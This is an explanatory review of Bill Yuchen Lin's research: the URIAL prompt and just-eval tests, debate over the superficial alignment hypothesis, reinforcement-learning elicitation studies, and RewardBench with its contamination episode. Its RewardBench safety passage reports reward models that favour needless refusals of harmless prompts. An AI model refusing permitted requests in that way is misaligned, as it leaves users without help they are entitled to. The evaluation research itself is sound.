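# Bill Yuchen Lin's influence on alignment evaluation and tuning-free alignment

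## URIAL: aligning a base model with a prompt, and how later tests rated it

A large language model starts out as a *base model*, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A base model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may repeat the question, add more questions or drift into background material, since all of these are plausible continuations of the text. Developers turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT through *post-training*. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights to fit example instructions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare answers, a second network (the *reward model*) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the assistant more likely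 to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers in this area call the whole process alignment, and by an aligned model they mean a helpful, honest and harmless conversational assistant. This is a narrower meaning than the one used in debates about the goals of advanced AI.

All this takes annotated data and a lot of computing. *In-context learning* needs less of both. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern with its weights unchanged. In 2023 Bill Yuchen Lin, then at the Allen Institute for AI, led a study of how far this alone could go. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a fixed prompt that makes a base model behave like an assistant, and a test set to measure the result. Lin and his colleagues tried this because a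 token-by-token comparison of base and tuned models suggested to them that post-training mostly changes style. Lin later led WildBench, a test built on real users' requests, and was one of twelve authors of RewardBench, a test of reward models.

### The prompt

URIAL has two parts, a system text and three examples. The team adapted the system text from the one for Meta's tuned model Llama-2-chat. It introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with headings that mark each query and answer. It specifies that answers should be helpful, honest, well structured, detailed and engaging, and must not contain harmful or false content, though the assistant may decline controversial topics. The user's query comes at the end, under the same heading as the example queries, so a base model is most likely to continue the document with another answer in the same style.

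One of URIAL's example queries asks for common types of renewable energy, and another asks how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. Both answers open with a greeting that addresses the question, give a numbered list with a topic and a line or two of detail for each item, and close with a summary and an offer of more help. The team chose this format because they had noticed that people preferred ChatGPT's structured, polite style to plain answers with the same facts. An ordinary instruction dataset might answer the energy question with only "solar energy, wind energy."

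In the remaining example, the user wants to torture a friend who stole some money. The team restyled this answer too, though a bare apology would have been enough to refuse. The answer expresses sympathy, declines, suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft to the authorities, and ends with a reminder that violence has serious consequences. The model has to learn both when and how to decline from a single refusal like this.

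The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so a server can process it once and store the result. The earlier method in Han's *In-Context Alignment* (2023) lacks this advantage because it retrieves an average of 9.4 examples similar to each new query, which changes the prompt every time.

Lin's team compared URIAL with three simpler ways of prompting the same base model, Llama-2-7B. On a scale of 1 to 5, a template with no examples (zero-shot prompting) averaged 2.90, a fixed set of plainly written examples 3.18, retrieved examples 3.72 and URIAL 4.33. The team concluded that well-styled examples beat relevant ones. The averages support this less strongly than they seem to, because much of URIAL's lead over retrieved examples comes from safety, where URIAL scored 4.29 and retrieved examples 2.17. On the other five aspects, URIAL averaged about 4.34 and retrieved examples about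 4.03.

### The test set and the scores of 2023

These scores come from just-eval-instruct (just-eval), a set of 1,000 instructions the team assembled from existing collections. Of these, 800 test helpfulness across everyday questions, writing, role-play, coding and mathematics, and 200 are malicious requests that test safety. GPT-4 and ChatGPT serve as *LLM judges*, language models that score other models' answers. GPT-4 rates each ordinary answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, with a short reason for each score. ChatGPT rates the answers to the malicious requests for safety. The separate scores were meant to reveal what a single overall score can hide, such as a judge's bias toward long or polite answers. Human annotators who compared pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based judgements 87.8% of the time.

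On this test, Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the developer's own SFT version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.74, against 4.67 for Meta's RLHF version. On the weaker Llama-2-7B, URIAL scored lower than the tuned version, 4.33 against 4.47, and the team concluded that tuning matters less when pre-training is good. Replacing URIAL's three examples with three others barely changed Mistral's score (4.64).

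Human readers saw smaller differences. On 100 sampled instructions, annotators rated the two Mistral answers as equal in 71.1% of cases, preferred URIAL's in 20.0% and preferred the tuned model's in 8.9%. The Llama-2-70B comparison was similar, with 75.1% ties. The system text includes instructions to write structured, detailed and engaging answers, and clarity, depth and engagement are three of the five qualities that the judge scores on ordinary instructions. A prompt can legitimately request what users want, but a test by the same team was likely to favor URIAL.

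Lin and colleagues wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need post-training. Their breakdown by task showed open models, including those prompted with URIAL, well behind OpenAI's on coding and mathematics. They recommended URIAL mainly as a baseline that anyone can reproduce, a way to check a base model during pre-training, and a fair way to compare base models.

### The MT-Bench comparison

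In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, an established benchmark that had supplied only 8% of just-eval. MT-Bench has 80 demanding questions in eight categories, from coding to role-play. Each question has a follow-up that depends on the first exchange, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The group compared nine base models using URIAL with the official tuned version of each.

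| Base model | First turn: URIAL / tuned | Second turn: URIAL / tuned | Average: URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
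| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 | 5.75 / 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

URIAL has the lower average in every pair. Poor re-implementation cannot be the reason, since seven of its nine scores come from the URIAL project's own code repository. URIAL does score higher on the first turn with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two base models on which Lin's team had reported its wins. So the 2023 finding held for single questions on the original models but did not carry over to newer ones, partly because the tuned models improved. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2, the tuned Mistral rose from 6.85 to 7.64, while the base model with URIAL fell from 6.67 to 6.27.

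Llama-3-70B with URIAL also scored below the older Llama-2-70B with URIAL, 6.40 against 7.11. Unless Meta's pre-training got worse, this casts doubt on using the prompt to rank base models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the best examples differ from one base model to the next, and most of these models did not exist when Lin's team chose its three examples. The category scores support the original caveat about coding and mathematics. Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 4.35 in coding and 3.80 in mathematics, while its tuned version scored 7.85 and 7.35.

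Most of the loss occurs in the second turn. Lin's team had said without qualification that URIAL can handle longer conversations, based on one sample dialogue about a cocktail. The EPFL group attributes the low scores to the lack of a follow-up example in the prompt. When they extended each of the three examples to two turns, the second-turn score on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. In a separate trial, they kept the original three examples and added three new two-turn ones under their own label, which scored slightly higher, at 6.71. The tuned model scores 7.73. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two-turn version of URIAL gained only 0.13. The missing examples therefore explain some of the weakness, perhaps half of it on Llama.

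Surprisingly, much of what looked like the effect of URIAL's examples on Mistral-7B-v0.2's MT-Bench score came from *decoding*, the procedure that picks each next token from the model's predictions. URIAL's code always takes the most probable token and penalizes tokens that have already appeared, which keeps a base model from looping. MT-Bench by default has no such penalty and, for some topics, picks tokens partly at random. With URIAL's settings, the model scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples, against 7.00 with the full prompt. Decoding does not explain the 2023 scores in the same way, because Lin's team used the same kind of decoding for its zero-shot baseline, which still scored far below URIAL. The tuned Mistral scored about the same under every setting, so fine-tuning seems to make a model robust to decoding settings in a way that the prompt does not.

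The group also tested parts of the examples separately. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, answers without their questions scored 6.94, almost as high as complete examples (6.99), while questions without answers did worse than an empty prompt. When each question was paired with an answer from a different category, so that the style was wrong as well as the content, the score fell to 4.13. This fits the view of Lin's team that the examples help mainly through the form of their answers, although mismatched content also did harm.

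Adding more examples to the prompt helps up to a point. Lin's team had tried eight and seen no clear gain over three. Zhao and colleagues drew theirs from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 high-quality synthetic instructions and answers. First-turn scores rose until the prompt held somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off below those of the tuned models. Second-turn scores fell as more single-turn examples were added. Choosing examples well helped more than adding many of them. Adding the best of 100 candidates to the original three raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. Since the group chose that example by its MT-Bench score, some of the gain may be specific to that benchmark. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, the same procedure helped Llama and slightly hurt Mistral.

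The comparison in the table is lopsided because official tuned models learn from far more data than any prompt can hold. The group therefore ran a fairer one, in which fine-tuning and prompting used the same SkillMix examples, starting with three. On first turns, Mistral-7B-v0.2 did equally well with either method up to about 50 examples, while on Llama-3.1-8B prompting was ahead between 3 and 30, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. On second turns, fine-tuning improved performance, even though every training example had a single turn, while prompting made it worse. A prompt is therefore a reasonable choice for someone with a few dozen good examples and one-off questions to answer, but a bad choice for a chatbot.

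### URIAL and just-eval in later work

Other groups have studied the prompt, tried to beat it as a baseline, and used it in place of post-training where data is scarce. Their results settle some points that the 2023 study left open, starting with which part of the prompt matters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, removed the headings, the system text and the examples in every combination and scored three sizes of Llama-2 on 200 just-eval items. The examples had the largest effect. Even the worst 7B configuration with examples averaged 4.19, while the best 70B configuration without them averaged 3.81. When the prompt included examples, the system text made little difference. This removes a concern about the original comparison, in which URIAL had a system text but the sets of plain and retrieved examples did not.

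Huang and colleagues then tried the prompt on tasks outside just-eval, where it did better than its MT-Bench results would suggest. With the default prompt, the 70B base model beat the official chat model on factual questions (34.3 against 29.4) and tool use (46.9 against 41.3). The base model without the prompt scored higher still on factual questions, at 42.2, so the prompt reduces recall somewhat, though less than tuning does. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions such as a length limit, the base model with URIAL scored 31.1 and the chat model 45.5. URIAL was again weak in multi-turn dialogue.

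The 2023 wins may also have depended on the judge. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024) rescored URIAL on five aspects in the helpfulness part of just-eval, using GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and stricter grader. Every score dropped, and the tuned models came out ahead. Mistral-7B scored 3.56 with URIAL and 3.66 when tuned, while Llama-2-70B scored 3.97 with URIAL and 4.07 when tuned. In the original scoring, the same five aspects average about 4.69 for Llama-2-70B with URIAL and 4.60 for the chat model. The tuned models also ran with a different system prompt in the 2024 test, so the judge may not be the only cause of the change. Because the margins are only a tenth or two of a point in either direction, it seems safer to call the 2023 result a draw than a win.

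Singla and colleagues needed those scores as a baseline for their own method, in which a language model repeatedly criticises and rewrites both the examples and the system text. Their method raised the Mistral base model's score to 4.06, above URIAL and above the tuned version with a basic prompt. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) also tried to beat URIAL by finding out why its examples work. They gave a base model one candidate example at a time, measured how much each just-eval score changed compared with no example, and averaged the change over 50 just-eval items. The traits that helped were long answers, a human tone, a three-part structure of introduction, steps and summary, and refusals that still offer useful information. Lin's team had already written most of these traits into URIAL by hand, which may be why the new examples, restyled by GPT-4o along these lines, gained little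 on the rest of just-eval. They scored 4.60 against URIAL's 4.50 on Mistral-7B, 4.16 against 4.15 on Llama-2-7B, and slightly below URIAL on OLMo-7B.

The case for a prompt is strongest in languages that lack instruction data, and Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) tested it there in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*. They translated just-eval into French and Spanish, corrected the translations by hand, and used a Basque version from a related 2026 project. In Basque, URIAL raised a base model's score from 2.98 to 3.99, while the tuned version scored 4.57. In English, URIAL nearly matched the tuned EuroLLM 9B (4.27 against 4.29) but fell far behind the tuned Llama 3.1 8B (3.85 against 4.62). Ponce and Etchegoyhen think a likely reason is that Llama's post-training included preference learning and EuroLLM's did not. If they are right, three good examples can replace much of SFT but less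 of the preference learning that follows.

URIAL helped very small models less. On Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 2.70, compared with 4.20 for the tuned version, and 13.4% of its answers were unusable because they never ended or switched to unrequested code.

Safety with URIAL was also uneven. In English, Ponce and Etchegoyhen found the two medium-sized models about as safe with URIAL as with tuning. In Spanish, the Llama model's safety score dropped to 3.69, compared with 4.93 for its tuned version, but rose to 4.85 with twelve examples in the prompt. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports poor results for URIAL on SafeEdit, a set of adversarial attacks much harder than the plain malicious requests in just-eval. It attributes these results to the failure of three fixed examples to generalise to such attacks.

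## Is alignment superficial? The token evidence and its critics

URIAL grew out of the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while post-training teaches it which formats from its training text to use when responding to users. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for post-training. To test this, the team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without RLHF. On 300 test prompts, annotators rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and 65% of the time when the comparison was with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

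This evidence is indirect, since a thousand examples could still change a model deeply. Lin's team tried to observe the change itself.

### Comparing two models token by token

The tuned model writes an answer, always taking its most probable token. For each position in that answer, the team gives the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and the base model ranks every possible next token by probability. If the tuned model's choice ranks first, the position is *unshifted*. If it ranks second or third, the position is *marginal*, and if it ranks lower, the position is *shifted*.

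Across 1,000 instructions, Lin and colleagues found that 77.7% of token positions were unshifted between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Shifted positions were similarly rare for Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two models tuned by SFT alone. Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were all at unshifted positions. The differences were largest early in an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and late in an answer the base model often gave it a probability close to 1. After the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the answer fluently by itself. The team concluded that base models have already learned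 enough to follow instructions and mainly need a suitable beginning.

In a 250-token answer, a 7.8% shift rate means about 20 shifted tokens. About 36 more are marginal, so the base model's first choice differs from the tuned model's at roughly 56 positions.

The test also has the base model predict each next token of an answer the tuned model wrote. By the point where the two models agree most, that text has already set the tone, the plan and often the key fact. If the base model generated the answer itself, always picking its most likely token, it would depart from the tuned model's text at the first disagreement and continue from its own output. Some of the late agreement would appear with any competent language model continuing an answer it didn't write.

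A later study using the same method shows that a high rate of agreement can prove little. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared a 32-billion-parameter *reasoning model*, which writes out long working before it answers, with 1.5-billion-parameter models not trained to do this. The small models agreed with it at about 70% of positions, not far below the 77.7% that Lin's team found, although they are much weaker at mathematics.

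The disagreement also did not fade over the course of an answer, whereas it does for chat models. Model size did not explain the disagreement, because a small reasoning model from the same family disagreed with the large one much less. The differing tokens still looked stylistic ("wait", "perhaps", "let") and clustered at the start of sentences. Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. They then had the large model write the first few tokens of sentences and a weaker model finish them. The pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance, so words that look stylistic can influence the content that follows.

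### Can a few tokens make the difference?

Two studies from 2026 tested this by swapping tokens between a base model and a version of it tuned with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (called RL in the rest of this section). This training rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved about 8% of the 2024 problems before RL and 25% after it. When the base model wrote the solutions but took the RL model's token wherever their predictions differed strongly, changing 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the text, was enough to match the RL model's accuracy. In the reverse test, 29 base-model tokens lowered the RL model's accuracy to the base model's level, even though most of them were plausible choices.

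At more than 90% of these points of strong disagreement, the RL model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three. Lin's test would count those positions as unshifted or marginal. The 92.2% figure could therefore include choices that decide whether an answer is right.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B. RL raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model recovered 90.5% of that gain when it borrowed the RL model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Forcing it to begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35%. The base model continues from each borrowed token, and its solutions grew to nearly twice their usual length. Position also mattered, since inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the score to 4.5%. In a sample of successful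 solutions, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

Both studies concern mathematics, so they do not contradict Lin's finding that chat tuning changes few tokens and that most of those are stylistic. But they weaken the inference that tuning is superficial because it changes few tokens.

### Separating style from skill

The LIMA and URIAL teams relied mainly on judgements of open-ended answers, where style matters a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested models on tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, coding and multi-step questions. They fine-tuned base models on increasing numbers of examples and classified the remaining errors in mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, consistent with the hypothesis. But reasoning errors kept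 falling, and accuracy rose roughly as a power law in the number of examples.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 chat examples or 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The chat-tuned model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the math-tuned model solved 46.5%, but when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the chat-tuned model's 84.4% of the time. On multi-step questions, GPT-4o favored the more accurate model by 57% to 20%, so style does not always determine its choice. The math result is still a serious reason for caution about measuring alignment with LLM judges, as just-eval does.

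Steady improvement with more data doesn't show whether the extra examples teach a model to reason or to apply reasoning it already has. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the two inside the network. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and an output layer converts that list into a score for each possible next token. The team froze all of the base model except its output layer, which they trained to imitate the chat model's predictions. They called whatever the base model gained this way superficial, because the layers that relate tokens to one another had not changed. The table gives the results for Llama-2, along with those for URIAL and fine-tuning on LIMA's data.

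| Version of Llama-2 | GSM8K accuracy, 7B / 13B | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% / 6.6% | 66% / 80% |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9% / 17.7% | 7% / 5% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% / 11.4% | 84% / 82% |
| New output layer only | 14.0% / 22.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Official chat model | 23.0% / 32.4% | 0% / 0% |

The new output layer recovered all of the safety gain but, on average, only 58% of the mathematics gain. The split was sharper with URIAL, which used three examples to remove most of the unsafe answers but barely helped the 7B model with mathematics. This fits the URIAL team's caveat that mathematics may need tuning.

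One of the problems shows what the new output layer failed to fix. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and gets $203. With the new output layer, it calculates the three subtotals correctly ($204, $160 and $330) but gives the total as $894. The chat model gives the correct total, $694. At the first digit of that total, the base model would have written 8 where the chat model wrote 6, but a count of shifted tokens gives this digit the same weight as a word like "Therefore".

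### Measuring superficiality in bits

Part of the trouble is that the hypothesis never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The *task complexity* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches the target with the model's help:

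C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

P_θ is the program with access to the model's weights, and score_T is its average score on the task. Apart from the model and standard software libraries, the program must contain everything it needs, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program need only a short one when a pre-trained model is available.

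Some of the programs they found are very short. Without a program, their three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Compression helps keep programs short. A program can store its prompt or training data using the model's own predictions, so text that the model rates as probable takes up few bits.

Prompts, including URIAL, produced the shortest useful programs. In this study, URIAL meant a task description plus a few examples, so the result supports the general method more than Lin's particular prompt. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples produced longer programs with higher scores, and stored weight changes produced the longest programs.

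Post-training greatly reduces the length required. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little beyond 10,000 bits. The post-training data included GSM8K training problems, which could explain part of the drop.

The definition also gives Vergara-Browne and colleagues a reply to both critiques. Against Raghavendra and colleagues, they argue that a short program can be enough to do a task well even if doing it as well as possible takes a very long one, so continued improvement with more data is compatible with the hypothesis. For Olmo3-32B, their best short program scored 72.2%, and allowing about 1.2 million bits raised the score to only 78.4%. Against Chen and colleagues, they argue that limiting the changes to the output layer is arbitrary. On Olmo3-7B, retraining that layer took a long program and gave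 low accuracy, so other small changes can bring out much more of what the base model contains.

The second reply seems right, so 58% should not be read as the superficial share of mathematical skill. The first limits what the measure can show, because the team found no principled cut-off for a "short" program or a "high" score and declined to choose one. The measure can be used to compare cases, but not to settle whether alignment is superficial. The team also acknowledges that no procedure can compute task complexity exactly, so their figures are upper bounds, and a shorter program may exist. They could not estimate how long a program would have to be without a model, so they cannot say how much information the model supplies.

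The case for superficiality is weak at the top of the range. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself at 16 bits per weight. The post-trained version reached 82.8%.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

The word "unlocking" in the title of Lin's paper suggests that the abilities are already there. Nathan Lambert, one of Lin's co-authors on RewardBench, largely agrees but calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. In his 2025 Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then make the car much faster over the year by adjusting the aerodynamics and other parts. Post-training likewise extracts and amplifies useful behavior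 from the base model. Lambert objects to calling this superficial, since RL on a few thousand problems can greatly improve a model's reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list him among the critics they answer, but they and Lambert hold similar views on where the ability comes from and differ mainly on how much it matters to bring it out.

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from giving base models more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, a measure known as pass@k. RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL-trained counterpart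 within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The team read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a smaller check of 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each within 64 attempts.

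If the base model already has the ability, better sampling might be enough to reach it. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) favored answers to which the base model assigns a higher overall probability, and reported single-attempt results on a par with RL. Zhang and colleagues got weaker results with the method. It recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain for three models on MATH-500, a set of easier problems, and brought no consistent benefit on AIME.

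Many-attempt comparisons can also miss new skills that RL teaches. In a blog post on their own experiments, Yuan and colleagues argue that these comparisons make RL look like mere re-ranking only on tasks the base model already does well, where a new skill has little room to show. Their paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), therefore uses invented functions that transform strings of text. After a model had learned the functions separately, RL on simple combinations taught it to handle unseen combinations, including longer ones, but ordinary next-token training on the same data did not.

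*OMEGA* (2025), co-written by Nouha Dziri of the URIAL team, seems to contradict this, but its results on combining skills are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. RL improved individual mathematical skills, but the models usually failed on problems that required two of them together. Their training had included no problems that combined the two skills, and Yuan and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained on single functions only. Accuracy in *OMEGA* also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

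Experiments with tool use offer modest evidence that RL can give models new abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models up to 64 attempts per problem. On each of two question sets, RL made five problems newly solvable and one no longer solvable. It brought no net gain in mathematics, which was not part of the training.

Two controlled studies from the summer of 2026 come closest to directly testing whether RL produces a new strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both ways. After RL on harder problems, models taught one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, while those taught both reached at least 95% because they learned which method suited which problem. None of the models taught one method developed the other.

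Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, did see a new strategy emerge. They trained a model from scratch to shorten strings of symbols one rule at a time, then gave it problems too long to finish that way within the length limit. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 17.5% of the test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid step, which the researchers could confirm because they knew every rule. They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on a logic task.

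The two studies differ in what counted as new. Abdulsalam and colleagues' shortcuts compress steps that the model could already take, whereas working backwards is a different plan. Training time may matter too. The shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of RL, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues stopped at 1,000 or earlier, although rounds are hard to compare across such different set-ups. In the symbol task, at least, "unlocking" is an incomplete description, because the base model supplied the rules but RL built the procedure that made the hardest problems solvable.

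## RewardBench and the leaderboards for reward models

An assistant trained with RLHF can pick up its reward model's mistakes, yet until 2024 developers had no common test for reward models. They could train an assistant with a reward model and judge the result, which was expensive, or measure how often the reward model agreed with human preferences collected for earlier projects. Accuracy on those older datasets stopped at 60% to 70% because the annotators often disagreed with one another, and newer datasets had no test sets.

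*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) introduced RewardBench to fill this gap. Nathan Lambert led the work, and Lin was fifth of twelve authors. Lin had co-written the papers behind two of the systems RewardBench tested, PairRM and Prometheus 2. Five of the twelve also co-wrote RewardBench 2, but Lin did not.

### How the benchmark works

Each of the 2,985 items consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

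| Section | Items | Chosen answer against rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good answer against a clearly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly a correct answer against a fluent one that misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against harmful text, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a version with an error |

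The team took most prompts from existing tests and paired the answers semi-automatically. In Chat, for example, some chosen answers came from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. People then checked the pairs by hand, except in some subsets that earlier researchers had already filtered. They discarded many pairs because both answers were wrong, but were told not to skip a pair just because it was hard. To keep reward models from succeeding by favoring longer answers, the team aimed for chosen answers no longer than the rejected ones. Reward models might still use other clues. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen answer is a reference solution and the rejected one is a language model's attempt, so a reward model might pick the right one by its style without checking the working.

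A pair counts as correct if the reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, by any margin. Suppose it scores three pairs (1.3, 0.9), (−4.0, −4.1) and (2.0, 2.5), with the chosen answer's score first. It gets the first two right and the third wrong, for an accuracy of 67%. Random guessing would average 50%.

Section scores are averages over items, except that Reasoning gives code and mathematics equal weight. A fifth section, Prior Sets, covers the older human-preference tests. Because these tests are noisy, the section counts half as much as the others. The top model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets. Its overall score is (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0.

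### Direct Preference Optimization and implicit rewards

Many open models learn from preferences through *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains the assistant on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. RewardBench can still test them, because the training leaves behind an implicit reward. In theory, the best model under the RLHF objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving for the reward gives:

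r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to answer y given prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, from which DPO training started. The constant β controls how far training may move the model from the reference. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

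Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer is −45 under the reference model and −40 after training, a gain of 5. The rejected answer goes from −40 to −38, a gain of 2. The pair counts as correct because the chosen answer gained more, even though the rejected answer is still more probable under the trained model. When Lambert and colleagues left out the reference model for 14 DPO models, every score fell by 4.5 to 18 points. Using a similar but wrong reference model reduced performance to about the level of guessing.

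### The first results

RewardBench tested more than 80 models. Of the 20 best open models, 18 scored above 90% on Chat, but only ArmoRM scored above 70% on Chat Hard. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat but only 31.3%, well below chance, on a set of Chat Hard pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction. An assistant trained with such a reward model could learn to give fluent answers to the wrong question.

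Reward models scored from 35% to 97% on reasoning. The two answers in many code pairs differ by only one or two tokens, so the best models can detect very small errors.

The reward models fell into three groups on safety. Some balanced refusal and helpfulness. Starling-RM-34B, for example, preferred a refusal for 97.4% of the prompts in one test that should be refused, and a real answer for 93.6% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. Others, such as Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, tended to prefer refusals for everything, and it got only 41.6% of those harmless prompts right. UltraRM-13b had the opposite problem. It got 94.8% of the harmless prompts right but preferred the refusal in only 18% of pairs involving dangerous requests. A single safety average would hide the difference between these two kinds of failure.

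### Uptake, contamination and offshoots

The public leaderboard grew to more than 150 entries, and its popularity soon exposed its vulnerability to contaminated training data. In the autumn of 2024, the developer Skywork reached the top with reward models trained on its own collection of 80,000 preference pairs. Lambert reported in a GitHub note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, that this collection accidentally overlapped with the benchmark. The overlapping data came from Magpie, a method that gives a language model an empty chat and collects the instructions it generates. According to the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Lambert thought Meta had probably trained its model on some of the benchmark's prompts, which would explain how the model could reproduce them. Skywork removed the overlapping items in version 0.2. For its next generation of reward models, described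 in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), it screened the training data against the prompts of every benchmark it used.

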